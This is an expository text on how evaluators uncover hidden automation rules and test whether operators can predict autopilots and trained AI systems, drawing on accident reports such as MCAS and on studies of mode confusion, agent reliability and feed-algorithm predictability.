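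Accident and incident reports can reveal further rules, but only after a rule has caused trouble. On 13 July 1996 an MD-11 was levelling off near Westerly, Rhode Island, when the first officer adjusted the vertical speed wheel seven times. Each adjustment interrupted the autopilot's capture of the altitude, which could not resume until two seconds after the wheel stopped moving. The aircraft went through its assigned altitude, and the captain pulled it up sharply by hand. One passenger was seriously hurt, and three other people had minor injuries.

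The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the airline's operations and training staff did not know about the two-second delay, and that the manufacturer's operations and training material did not mention it. But Vakil and Hansman found it in a 1992 Honeywell pilot's guide, where it appears as a way for the pilot to leave altitude capture briefly. A rule unknown to an airline may be in a document its pilots do not use, so an evaluator should also collect the component makers' documents.

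Some hidden rules prevent a warning. For example, certain windshear detectors give no alert while the flaps are moving, because the disturbed airflow could cause a false alarm. On 2 July 1994, a DC-9 flew into severe windshear near Charlotte while its flaps were moving, and the alert stayed off for seven seconds. Vakil and Hansman report that this delay contributed to the crash that followed. The reference model should therefore list the conditions that block an alert as well as those that trigger one.

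### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version worked under these conditions:

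(autopilot is off) AND (flaps are fully up) AND (either sensor reads an angle of attack above the threshold) → MCAS trims the nose down

Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down trim with the switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS and, if it kept reading high, trigger it again each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up.

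Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not, and classed this hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification relied on assumptions, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and immediately trim against it. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim.

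Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have made the column shake to warn of a stall and produced messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On each of the three flights the NTSB reviewed, the crew had to deal with these warnings as well as the nose-down trim.

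| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Trimmed against several inputs, then used the cutout switches. The captain turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again | Landed, using manual trim |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Trimmed against more than 20 inputs in six minutes, but not fully at the end | Crashed, killing 189 |
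| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Apparently used the cutout switches while the nose was still trimmed down, then turned electric trim back on shortly before impact | Crashed, killing 157 |

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of so many warnings at once. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report is evidence that the crews responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would, but three flights cannot show how other crews would have responded or how much the additional warnings contributed.

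Pilots' knowledge of MCAS changed between the two accidents. The NTSB has said that Boeing gave all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS shortly after the Lion Air crash, four months before the Ethiopian crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA also ordered an expanded runaway stabiliser procedure that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to leave the switches in cutout.

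Neither Lion Air crew had this guidance. Indonesian investigators attributed the accident partly to pilots never having been told how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned (Karmini and Mason, 2019, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). KNKT's final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), also examines Boeing's assumptions about how quickly crews would recognise and react to a failure. It lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), so missing information was only part of the explanation. The crew of the previous flight found the switches that stopped MCAS without any guidance on it.

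Investigators disagree about what caused the second accident. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau concluded in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, caused by a false sensor reading. The bureau also cited a lack of MCAS documentation for flight crews. The NTSB called this misleading because operators had received the information by then. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played an even greater role than design and certification mistakes.

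The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, so they seem to have known at least part of the procedure. Adding a missing function to the manual does not show that pilots can recognise it amid several warnings. To test that, an evaluator would have to simulate the faulty sensor itself, with every warning it causes.

### Allowed and observed transitions

A complete reference model may contain far more transitions than an evaluator can test on operators. The evaluator can choose among them by comparing the transitions the automation allows with those that occur in service. Vakil and Hansman do this with two tables, each with starting modes as rows and ending modes as columns. In the first table, a cell contains 1 if the automation allows that transition and 0 if it does not. In the second, it contains the transition's share of all the mode changes that observers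 recorded. The evaluator looks for transitions marked 1 in the first table whose share in the second is zero or nearly zero.

Vakil and Hansman's example uses mode changes that Asaf Degani observed on Boeing 757 passenger flights. The most frequent change was between following a heading the pilot had selected and following the programmed route, with vertical navigation active throughout. They attribute this to air traffic controllers, who often give pilots a heading to fly and later let them return to the route. On the observed flights, some modes led to only one other mode, and two modes used on the approach had no exits, although the 757 allows exits from both, usually into go-around mode.

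An empty cell is weak evidence that a transition never happens. Vakil and Hansman left out transitions that made up less than 2% of the observations, so some of the empty cells represent changes that did occur. Even in a complete record, a transition that is absent from 1,000 independent mode changes could still account for up to about 3 in every 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The pattern of transitions also depends on an airline's procedures and training, so a table from one airline may be wrong for another.

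An evaluator should first test the rare transitions that change the flight path most or leave the least time to recover, and a go-around close to the ground does both.

A frequent transition can also depend on a condition that rarely matters, and the tables don't show this because they count only pairs of modes. A 737 changes from vertical speed to altitude capture on many ordinary flights, so pilots would seem, from the table, to be familiar with this transition. The linger timer is one of the conditions for the change, but it affects the outcome only when someone turns the altitude knob just as the aircraft is about to level off. The evaluator therefore needs to count how often each condition decides the outcome, as well as how often each transition occurs.

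## Checking whether the design allows a usable mental model

Once evaluators know what a system does, they can ask whether anyone could predict it. Vakil and Hansman divide predictability into two parts: how well the operator works out what the system will do from the information available, and how predictable the system would be to a perfect operator who interpreted all of that information correctly. The perfect operator's performance is an upper limit that training can help real operators approach but cannot raise.

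### Hidden states, difficult rules and unobservable causes

Suppose pressing a button produces one response 70% of the time and a different one 30% of the time, and the operator sees nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two cases. The operator's best strategy is to predict the common response every time, which will be right 70% of the time. Whether a better display would help depends on why the response varies.

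The machine's behavior may depend on a setting that it records but does not show clearly. If the designer displays the setting clearly, an operator who knows what it does can predict the behavior every time. An Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 people, had a display with this kind of fault. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is about 1,000 feet a minute according to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004). The autopilot was in vertical speed mode, and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The control panel showed the two targets almost identically, with only a label and a decimal point to tell them apart. Newer A320s show four digits for a vertical speed and two for an angle.

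A display helps less when the operator can already see everything relevant but the rules are too numerous or too inconsistent to remember or apply in time. The ceiling is then 100%, but operators fall short of it. A display can reduce what they have to remember by showing which conditions currently hold, and can announce the next mode change. But an operator deciding whether to press a button needs to know what would happen afterwards, in a situation the display does not yet show.

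If the response depends on something nobody can observe, such as a condition no sensor measures, the machine cannot display it in advance. It can report which response occurred, but the ceiling stays at 70%. Pilots face a similar limit when they lose the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Many automatic landing systems keep the most recent rate of descent, because the interruption may be brief. Nothing available to the pilots or the autopilot at that moment shows whether the signal will return or the transmitter has failed. Pilots can learn that the descent will continue, but they cannot predict whether the aircraft will pick up the beam again.

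An evaluator can separate these causes by experiment. The first step is to give the machine the same input several times, starting from the same recorded state. If its responses vary, displaying that state will not make it fully predictable. If they do not vary, the evaluator can show operators the complete state and the rules. Operators who then predict well had lacked information, while those who still make mistakes or take too long are struggling with the rules themselves.

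### Counting the paths through a transition

To measure how difficult a rule is, Vakil and Hansman borrowed cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe introduced in 1976 for computer programs. It counts the linearly independent paths through a program, meaning those that nobody could construct by combining the others. The analyst draws the program as points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). If *e* is the number of edges, *n* the number of nodes and *t* the number of end points, the complexity *v* is:

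*v* = *e* − *n* + *t* + 1

In the diagram of a mode transition, the nodes are the starting mode, each condition, and each end point, which is a combination of a new mode and a new target value. With one condition, there are three nodes and three edges. One edge leads from the starting mode to the condition, one leads from the condition to the new mode if the condition holds, and one leads back if it does not. The complexity is 3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 2. If a second condition must also hold (AND), the diagram gains one node and two edges, and the complexity rises to 3. If either condition is enough (OR), there is also a second edge out of the starting mode, and the complexity is 4.

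Vakil and Hansman reduce this to a shorter formula:

*v* = *C* + *B* + *t*

Here *C* is the number of conditions and *B* is the number of extra branches that ORs create. The two formulas agree only if *B* counts just the branches that lead to the same target, because *t* already counts alternatives with different targets. The table applies the shorter formula to how an MD-11 changes altitude.

| Transition on the MD-11 | Conditions | OR branches | End points | Score |
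|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed to a new vertical speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vertical speed to altitude capture | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Altitude capture to vertical speed | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Altitude capture to altitude hold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Altitude hold to vertical speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The transition that scores 5 can happen in two ways. The aircraft captures the selected altitude if it is close enough to that altitude and the linger timer is not running, or it captures a nearby altitude when the pilot pushes the altitude knob. The transition therefore has three conditions and two possible targets. With eight edges and six nodes, the longer formula also gives 8 − 6 + 2 + 1 = 5.

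The transition that scores 10 also depends on a hidden state. Turning the altitude knob during altitude capture returns the aircraft to vertical speed mode only if it was in that mode before the capture began, and no display shows the previous mode. A designer could display the previous mode, but the pilot would still have to consider six other conditions.

These scores depend partly on how the analyst writes the rules. "A and B" means the same as "not (not-A or not-B)", but the first version scores 3 and the second scores 4. In another of Vakil and Hansman's examples, two branches share a pair of conditions, and counting the pair once instead of twice reduces the score from 10 to 8. So an evaluator has to write all the rules in the same style and at the same level of detail before comparing them. Vakil and Hansman used only the rules in the flight crews' manuals, which they considered close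 to what pilots had learned in training.

### The transitions pilots find difficult

Vakil and Hansman then checked whether the transitions that pilots find difficult tended to have high scores. They recruited pilots through industry contacts and mailing lists about cockpit automation, asked each to name the three most complex transitions on their aircraft, and received 93 usable responses. They had detailed enough manuals to score 29 of the named transitions, on the Boeing 737 and 757 and the Airbus A320. For comparison, they scored 33 typical transitions, taken from all the non-emergency modes in the autopilot sections of the 737-300 and 757 manuals.

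| Average per transition | Difficult, according to pilots (29) | Typical (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| OR branches | 1.62 | 0.67 |
| End points | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 6.45 | 3.91 |

The averages differ by about 2.5, mostly because the difficult transitions had more conditions and branches. Vakil and Hansman compared the same aircraft and reported a difference of 1.4 at the 95% confidence level, which is presumably the lower end of the likely range.

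Something else could explain this correlation. About 70% of the transitions that pilots named concerned vertical flight, for which cockpits had no equivalent of the moving map that shows an aircraft's horizontal path. Pilots may have found these transitions difficult because of the poor display, the complex rules, or both. The pilots were also volunteers from a mailing list about automation, so they may not be typical. In addition, the score leaves out any rule that is missing from the manual. The 737's altitude knob, for example, depends on a timer that Vakil and Hansman did not find in the training material.

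The survey also asked pilots to compare the transitions they had named with two routine ones, which scored 2 and 5. Most pilots rated the ones they had named as more complicated than either, and by a wider margin over the one that scored 2. Among the difficult transitions, however, those with higher scores were not rated as more complicated. Vakil and Hansman suggest that this is because they scored the rules in the manuals, whereas each pilot has a different mental model. An evaluator can therefore use the score to choose which transitions to test, but there is no evidence yet that it can rank the difficult ones or that operators stop coping above a particular score.

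### Rules that do not follow a pattern

A long list of rules is easier to remember if the rules follow a pattern. Vakil and Hansman blame piecemeal development for the lack of a consistent overall model in the nine airliner types they examined. Manufacturers kept adding functions to older autopilots, and the later designers did not always know the original logic. They had only the finished system and its documents, so they had to form their own mental models of it, much as pilots do. Other researchers had found that operating systems and telephone-switching software also became less consistent as they grew. This explanation is plausible, but Vakil and Hansman inferred it from manuals, interviews and contact with manufacturers, and did not trace how particular inconsistencies arose.

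An evaluator can look for inconsistencies by listing every way the system can enter a given mode. Vakil and Hansman did this for altitude capture. From vertical speed mode and flight level change mode, the aircraft captures the selected altitude as it approaches, unless the linger timer is running. The timer appears not to matter when the aircraft enters capture from vertical navigation mode. Once the aircraft is following the glide slope, it will not capture an altitude. Each rule may have a good reason, but a pilot who has learned one cannot safely assume that it applies in the other modes.

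Vakil and Hansman tested the effect of consistency with pocket calculators. They asked 22 graduate students in science and engineering to predict what a calculator would show after four keystrokes. Half answered for an ordinary calculator, on which a user adds 3 and 5 by pressing 3 + 5 =. The others answered for a reverse Polish calculator, which takes the operation last (3 Enter 5 +). The questions exhaustively covered a reduced set of keys, so they included many sequences nobody would normally type.

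The students were right 89.8% of the time about the reverse Polish calculator and 80.7% of the time about the ordinary one, a statistically significant difference. Many mistakes about the ordinary calculator arose because it fills in missing numbers inconsistently. After 30 + = it adds zero and shows 30, but after 4 × = = it multiplies by 4 twice and shows 64. If the user presses a second operation, it replaces the first, so 5 + − 3 = gives 2. The reverse Polish calculator requires input in a strict order, and its users mostly made mistakes about what happens to the numbers after an error.

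Vakil and Hansman tested each student on the type of calculator he or she knew best, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who have learned reverse Polish notation may understand calculators better. The groups' scores on a standard mathematics test did not differ significantly, so a difference in mathematical ability is less likely, but the groups could still have differed in experience.

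Very few students answered certain sequences correctly, though most did well on the rest. Careless operators would make mistakes on different cases, so when most fail on the same one, the cause is more likely to be the design or something they all learned incorrectly.

A design can also seem consistent to its engineers but inconsistent to its operators. One example is the A310 that pitched up on approach to Orly and stalled before its crew recovered it. Its designers seem to have assumed that an aircraft always flies towards its selected altitude. That is true for most of a flight but not on approach, when pilots have already selected the higher altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing.

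Pilots expected the aircraft to keep climbing or descending as before. That rule may suit an approach better, but it also has an awkward exception, because the aircraft would fly away from the selected altitude in a mode that normally flies towards it. The pilots' rule and the designers' rule have the same structure and differ only in what one condition refers to, so they have the same cyclomatic complexity, and counting paths would not reveal the disagreement. The designers' rule appears to be the same on the A310, A320, A330 and A340. After the incident, Airbus warned pilots to observe the flap speed limits, which should make the mode change rarer but does not alter its effect.

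### Running two models side by side

Researchers can also search for such disagreements automatically. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann write one model of the machine and another of what the user believes about it. They then run the two models together and record the pair of states they reach at each step.

For example, an imaginary pump has one button, Start. In the pump's "ready" state, pressing Start fills a tank. After ten idle minutes, the pump changes without any indication to its "rinse" state, in which pressing Start empties the tank. A green light is on in both states, and the manual says only that Start fills the tank when the light is green.

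| Event | State of the pump | State in the user's model |
|---|---|---|
| User switches the pump on | Ready | Ready |
| Ten minutes pass | Rinse | Ready |
| User presses Start | Emptying the tank | Filling the tank |

Both models change state when the user can observe an event, such as pressing Start, but only the machine's model changes state when the user cannot, as with the ten-minute change. Sometimes the user can tell that something has happened but not what. If the pump beeped once when it finished filling and once when it finished emptying, the user's model could represent both events only as "a beep".

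The evaluator then checks every pair the models can reach. A pair is a fault if the machine does something observable that has no corresponding step in the user's model, or if the pair breaks a requirement of the task. If the task requires the user to know whether the tank is filling or emptying, the last row of the table is a fault. A red light in the rinse state would correct it, as long as the manual also explained what Start does when the light is red.

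The user is surprised only in the last row, one step after the models diverged. Bredereke and Lankenau give an example with a longer delay, in which the machine has four modes and the user knows about three. The models diverge at the second input, but the user's predictions don't go wrong until the fourth. An evaluator investigating a surprise therefore has to look at what happened before the operator noticed it.

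Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, give an exact definition of the mismatch. Let *S* be the user's mental model and *P* the system as the user perceives it. There is no mode confusion if:

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*S*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*S*)

A trace is a sequence of events, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that may be blocked after it. Under the definition, the system must therefore never do anything that the user's model rules out, and never block an event that the model requires. Bredereke and Lankenau apply the definition only to differences that matter for safety. For the robotic wheelchair they studied, they treat all speeds above 80 centimetres a second as "fast".

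A user can satisfy this definition without being able to predict much. If the pump's manual listed both filling and emptying the tank as possible results of pressing Start, neither outcome would contradict the user's model. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this, because people who know that they do not know what will happen are not surprised. Their wheelchair can detect a wall behind it that the user cannot see. By their definition, a user who knows that the chair may stop for unseen walls is not confused, even if they cannot predict when it will stop. Yet Bredereke and Lankenau also say that mode confusion is bound to occur when the user's senses miss relevant events. The task requirements in Degani and Heymann's method are important because they specify what the user has to be able to predict, so a vague model cannot pass.

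The main practical limit on formal verification is the size of the model. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) describes the method as a way to prove whether an "appropriately scaled" model has a desired property. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations, and adding a model of the user multiplies that number. The evaluator usually has to simplify the system first, and the proof applies only to the simplified version.

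### The MD-88 and Rushby's claim

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this idea with model checking, in which software explores every state a model can reach. The software looks for sequences of events that make the system's behaviour diverge from the operator's mental model. Each sequence shows where engineers might change the design or an airline might revise its training or procedures.

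One test case was an incident in which an MD-88 was supposed to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. The captain had set the autopilot to capture that altitude. He then adjusted the vertical speed, which disarmed the capture without his knowledge, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. A simple model of this incident has one variable for whether the capture is armed and another for whether the captain believes it is. Adjusting the vertical speed changes only the first. The software checks after every step whether the two agree, so it would report this sequence as a mismatch.

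Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) report in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* that Rushby and his colleagues showed their approach could describe and predict the MD-88 conflict. Because researchers already knew about the incident, this is weaker evidence that the approach would find unreported conflicts.

Rushby also argued more broadly, in a passage quoted by Bredereke and Lankenau, that most of the automation surprises in the literature occur because the design is so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than because operators hold mistaken beliefs.

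This claim depends on the word "plausible". A complete description of any machine with a finite number of states is an accurate model of it, so the question is whether a person could learn and use that description. In the MD-88 incident, the captain needed only one more rule, that adjusting the vertical speed can cancel the capture, so the incident is not a strong example. The MD-11 transition with seven conditions is a better candidate, but someone would still have to test whether trained pilots can learn it. To show that *most* surprises are of this kind, someone would also have to count them by cause, and the passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote contains no such count.

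Bredereke and Lankenau report a criticism from Hourizi and Johnson, who put more weight on perception. They argue that people tend to notice evidence for the mode they expect and overlook evidence against it. If they are right, a pilot may miss a mode change even when a well-designed autopilot displays it clearly.

### Objections to assuming a user's model

Pizziol and colleagues object that these formal checks require the analyst to assume what the crew believes, so the results may describe an imaginary user. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that extracting a real person's model is difficult and expensive. People learn and forget, and during a task they use only the knowledge that seems relevant.

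The check can be useful even if the model does not describe any particular person. Rushby suggests taking the model from human factors experts or from training materials. If a model from the training materials does not match how the system behaves, a pilot who learned everything the course taught could still make the wrong prediction. Bredereke and Lankenau similarly argue that a problem found with an imperfect model has some chance of occurring with real users.

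An evaluator can also start with the correct model and remove whatever operators are likely to forget. Javaux's work on how pilots simplify rules suggests what to remove, such as the 1,000-foot condition for levelling off after a go-around. If the altered model leads to a dangerous mismatch, the design relies on pilots remembering a condition they rarely encounter.

Other methods do not need a complete user model. An evaluator can check a design for six features that Leveson and her colleagues identified as possible contributors to mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes the operator did not command, poor feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects. Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which works backwards from a hazard. The analyst identifies an unsafe action, asks what false belief would make it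 seem reasonable, and looks for ways the design could produce that belief. In the MD-88 incident, the unsafe action was failing to level off by hand, and the false belief was that the capture was still armed. The analyst would then look for anything that could disarm the capture without the crew noticing. The analyst needs to consider only one false belief at a time, but still has to think of each one.

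Pizziol and colleagues propose using diagrams called Petri nets instead. One token marks the autopilot's current state, and another marks the state the pilot has reason to believe it is in. A command from the pilot moves both tokens, but an automatic change that the pilot does not notice moves only the first. This mismatch blocks later transitions that require the tokens to be in matching positions. Software can search for these blocked transitions without a list of every false belief a pilot might hold.

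This method assumes that pilots understand the autopilot's logic perfectly, so it can find changes they miss but not rules they have learned wrongly. The analyst also has to judge which signals pilots will overlook. Pizziol and colleagues found three potential conflicts in an autopilot they designed for their study. In one, they assumed that pilots would not notice the new vertical speed, even though the display showed it in red.

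They then tested all three conflicts on ten general aviation pilots in a flight simulator.

| What the autopilot did | How the pilots responded |
|---|---|
| Began to climb from level flight because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | Eight did not notice, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft |
| Disconnected above the maximum speed, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm | All ten noticed, but three did not handle it correctly |
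| Levelled off during a descent because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | All ten noticed, but only one said he understood why |

The results support the assumption about the red display, since most pilots missed the first change. They do not show how many conflicts the method would overlook, because the scenario was built around the three it had found. All three had the same pattern in the Petri net, yet one went largely unnoticed and the other two puzzled or misled pilots who saw them happen. The analysis could identify where pilots might lose track of the autopilot, but finding out what they would do next required testing them.

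## Predicting systems that were trained rather than programmed

Model checking and Petri nets both start from the rules that engineers wrote into an autopilot. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. Its developers write a program with billions of adjustable numbers, then train it by running it on many examples and adjusting the numbers to improve its output. The final numbers determine what the model does, but no engineer chose them individually, and nobody can read a list of modes and transitions from them.

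An evaluator therefore has to run the system on many inputs and record what it does, so the reference model is a sample of its behaviour. Unlike a correct rule for an autopilot, which covers every case that meets its conditions, a sample covers only the inputs someone tried and, with less certainty, others like them. The evaluator also has to record the software version and the system's instructions, tools and settings, because changing any of these may change the results.

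The software around a model usually follows programmed rules, which the evaluator can still list. A coding agent, for example, is an AI model that reads and edits a programmer's files. Many programmers use a file named .gitignore to list files that their version-control program should leave out. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that a user who thinks the agent cannot read those files may inadvertently send sensitive data to an outside company. This user has applied one program's rule to another, much as Javaux's pilots did between modes. Documentation and a few trials can establish which files the agent can read, but the evaluator has to sample the agent's behavior to find out what it does with them.

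### Variation between runs, wordings and versions

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, which required web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks, in which the agent could change bookings or issue refunds.

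The agents attempted each task five times. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and the researchers set it to zero wherever the developer allowed it. The results still varied. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding in a large model can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Users cannot see this, so no display could show them in advance which result they will get.

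To measure the variation, let *p* be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The agent's outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of:

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four have the same result, and 0.04 if only three do. An agent that always fails a task scores as well as one that always succeeds, because a user can predict the result in both cases.

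Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because those models have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the general tasks.

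Five runs are weak evidence about any single task. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 successes in a row.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", can also change whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues produced five paraphrases of each instruction and divided the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original. Some models lost much more accuracy than others. Yet most models performed well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, which a user might expect to cause more trouble than rewording. The ratio probably understates the problem for someone trying to predict a particular task, because average accuracy stays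 the same if rewording makes an agent fail at a task it had completed and complete one it had failed.

A sample also goes out of date when the developer updates the model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time to catch declines that might otherwise go unnoticed. However, they compared different models and did not follow one service through its updates, so their results do not show how much of what users have learned still holds after an update.

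Despite this variation, language models can behave regularly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical model that infers a language model's beliefs from its answers to questions about probability, then uses them to predict its decisions. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the statistical model to answers to questions framed in two ways and predicted answers under a third framing. They did the same with subject areas. For the most capable language models, the predictions scored close to 1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Less capable models were much harder to predict. A person who has seen only a few of a model's answers may therefore miss regularities that a program can find by processing many of them.

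### Available, compact and aligned

A theory published in January 2026 is an attempt to specify which algorithms people can predict. Under this theory, an algorithm can be predictable even to people who don't know how it works inside. People predict how objects fall without understanding general relativity, and anyone can look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and predict how a good program for telling them apart will label it.

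According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three criteria, which correspond to recognising what matters, representing it and applying the representation:

- **Available.** The concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind in that setting. Most people would not think of the difference between an American crow and a common raven, so they could not predict a program that sorts birds this way.
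- **Compact.** People can hold the concept as a single idea. Likes, views and reposts can combine into "engagement", but ten dog breeds with nothing in common remain ten separate things to remember.
- **Aligned.** When people apply the concept, they reach the same result as the algorithm. A program that is supposed to tell cats from dogs but often makes mistakes fails this test.

Whether an algorithm meets the criteria depends on who is predicting it, just as a physician may recognise one disorder in what a patient sees as a list of separate symptoms. An evaluator therefore has to say which operators the judgement applies to.

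The criteria also describe some of the autopilot problems fairly well. The Boeing 737's linger timer was not available to pilots, the MD-11 transition with seven conditions is not compact, and the designers' rule for the A310 at Orly was not aligned with the pilots'. However, the evidence for the theory comes only from social media feeds.

### Predicting 25 social media feeds

The researchers tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States. They assigned an average of 50 people to each of 25 algorithms, which ranked political posts from Twitter/X in different ways. The table shows six of the algorithms and how the researchers classified them.

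| What the algorithm ranks by | How it computes this | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Reads a count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe toxicity | Deep learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | Counts characters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, with the order reversed depending on the number of likes | Language model and a count | Yes | No | Yes |
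| How caring the post is | Deep learning model of moderate accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most likes, with random errors added | Reads a count and swaps some posts | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants first spent at least a minute studying a feed with highly ranked posts at the top and low-ranked ones at the bottom. They then saw ten pairs of posts, chose which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. The test consisted of 30 more pairs without feedback. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

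Participants were right 85% of the time on average when the algorithm met all three criteria and 54% of the time otherwise. Accuracy was 79.6% for even the least predictable of the five algorithms that met the criteria, and 61.6% for the most predictable of the other twenty. The complexity of the computation did not explain the difference, since people could predict the deep learning model that rated toxicity but not the simple count of commas.

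In the statistical analysis, only the term for meeting all three criteria together was significant. Its coefficient of 1.826 corresponds to multiplying the odds of a correct prediction by 6.2. The researchers describe this as the difference between algorithms that meet all the criteria and those that meet none, but that comparison must also include the smaller terms. Adding them gives a total of 2.19, or about nine times the odds.

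Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers rated how closely each description matched the real one. The paper reports that 61% of the people who saw a qualifying algorithm gave a close or complete match. However, it counts 125 such matches, and about 50 people saw each of the five qualifying algorithms, so the share should be about 50%. Among the other thousand or so participants, only eight described the algorithm closely.

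About half the people with a qualifying algorithm therefore did not describe it closely, yet the group's average score was 85%. Some relied on features that happened to give the same order as the algorithm. Ranking the test posts by replies, reposts or views always agreed with ranking them by likes, and choosing the less toxic post agreed with the writing-quality algorithm 85% of the time. Like Kempton's valve theory of the thermostat, these false models predicted well as long as the usual correlations held.

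People whose descriptions completely matched the correct rule were right 97.5% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the rule rather than applying it. When engagement played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants still thought it did. Some added more features after getting practice questions wrong, and ended up with a list such as views, reposts and date but no idea how to combine them, which made their description hard to disprove and nearly useless for prediction.

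### How strong the theory is

The alignment criterion comes close to assuming the conclusion. If people think of the right concept, hold it as one idea and reach the same results as the algorithm, they have already predicted it. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from how they built the theory. The experiment is more informative about the other two criteria than about alignment, because people did little better than guessing even on the comma count, which was exact. Five of the other algorithms had random errors added to their rankings, so even someone who knew the rule would have got some of those pairs wrong.

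The researchers also used their own judgment to decide which criteria each algorithm met, and some cases fit poorly. One algorithm ranked posts by how much they mentioned time. The researchers classed it as unavailable, but people predicted it correctly slightly more than 60% of the time. They classed writing quality as available, but few participants identified it completely. The researchers suggest that future work use more independent measures, such as asking people to list every rule they think a feed might follow. An evaluator who uses the theory should collect such measures before the prediction test, so that the scores cannot influence the classification.

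An earlier version of the experiment supported the theory less clearly. When posts were ranked by the ratio of likes to views, people predicted the ranking better than the theory allowed. The researchers found that many had used other features that gave a similar order. In a follow-up, they chose posts for which those features no longer matched the ratio, and accuracy fell. They dropped that ranking and two others before running the version with 25 algorithms. Their explanation is convincing, but they revised the test after seeing where the results fit the theory poorly.

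The researchers admit that some of the algorithms were contrived. One ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their engagement figures. Platforms use few of these rankings, and none of the algorithms adapted to the individual user. Every test pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, and posts closer together would probably be harder to order.

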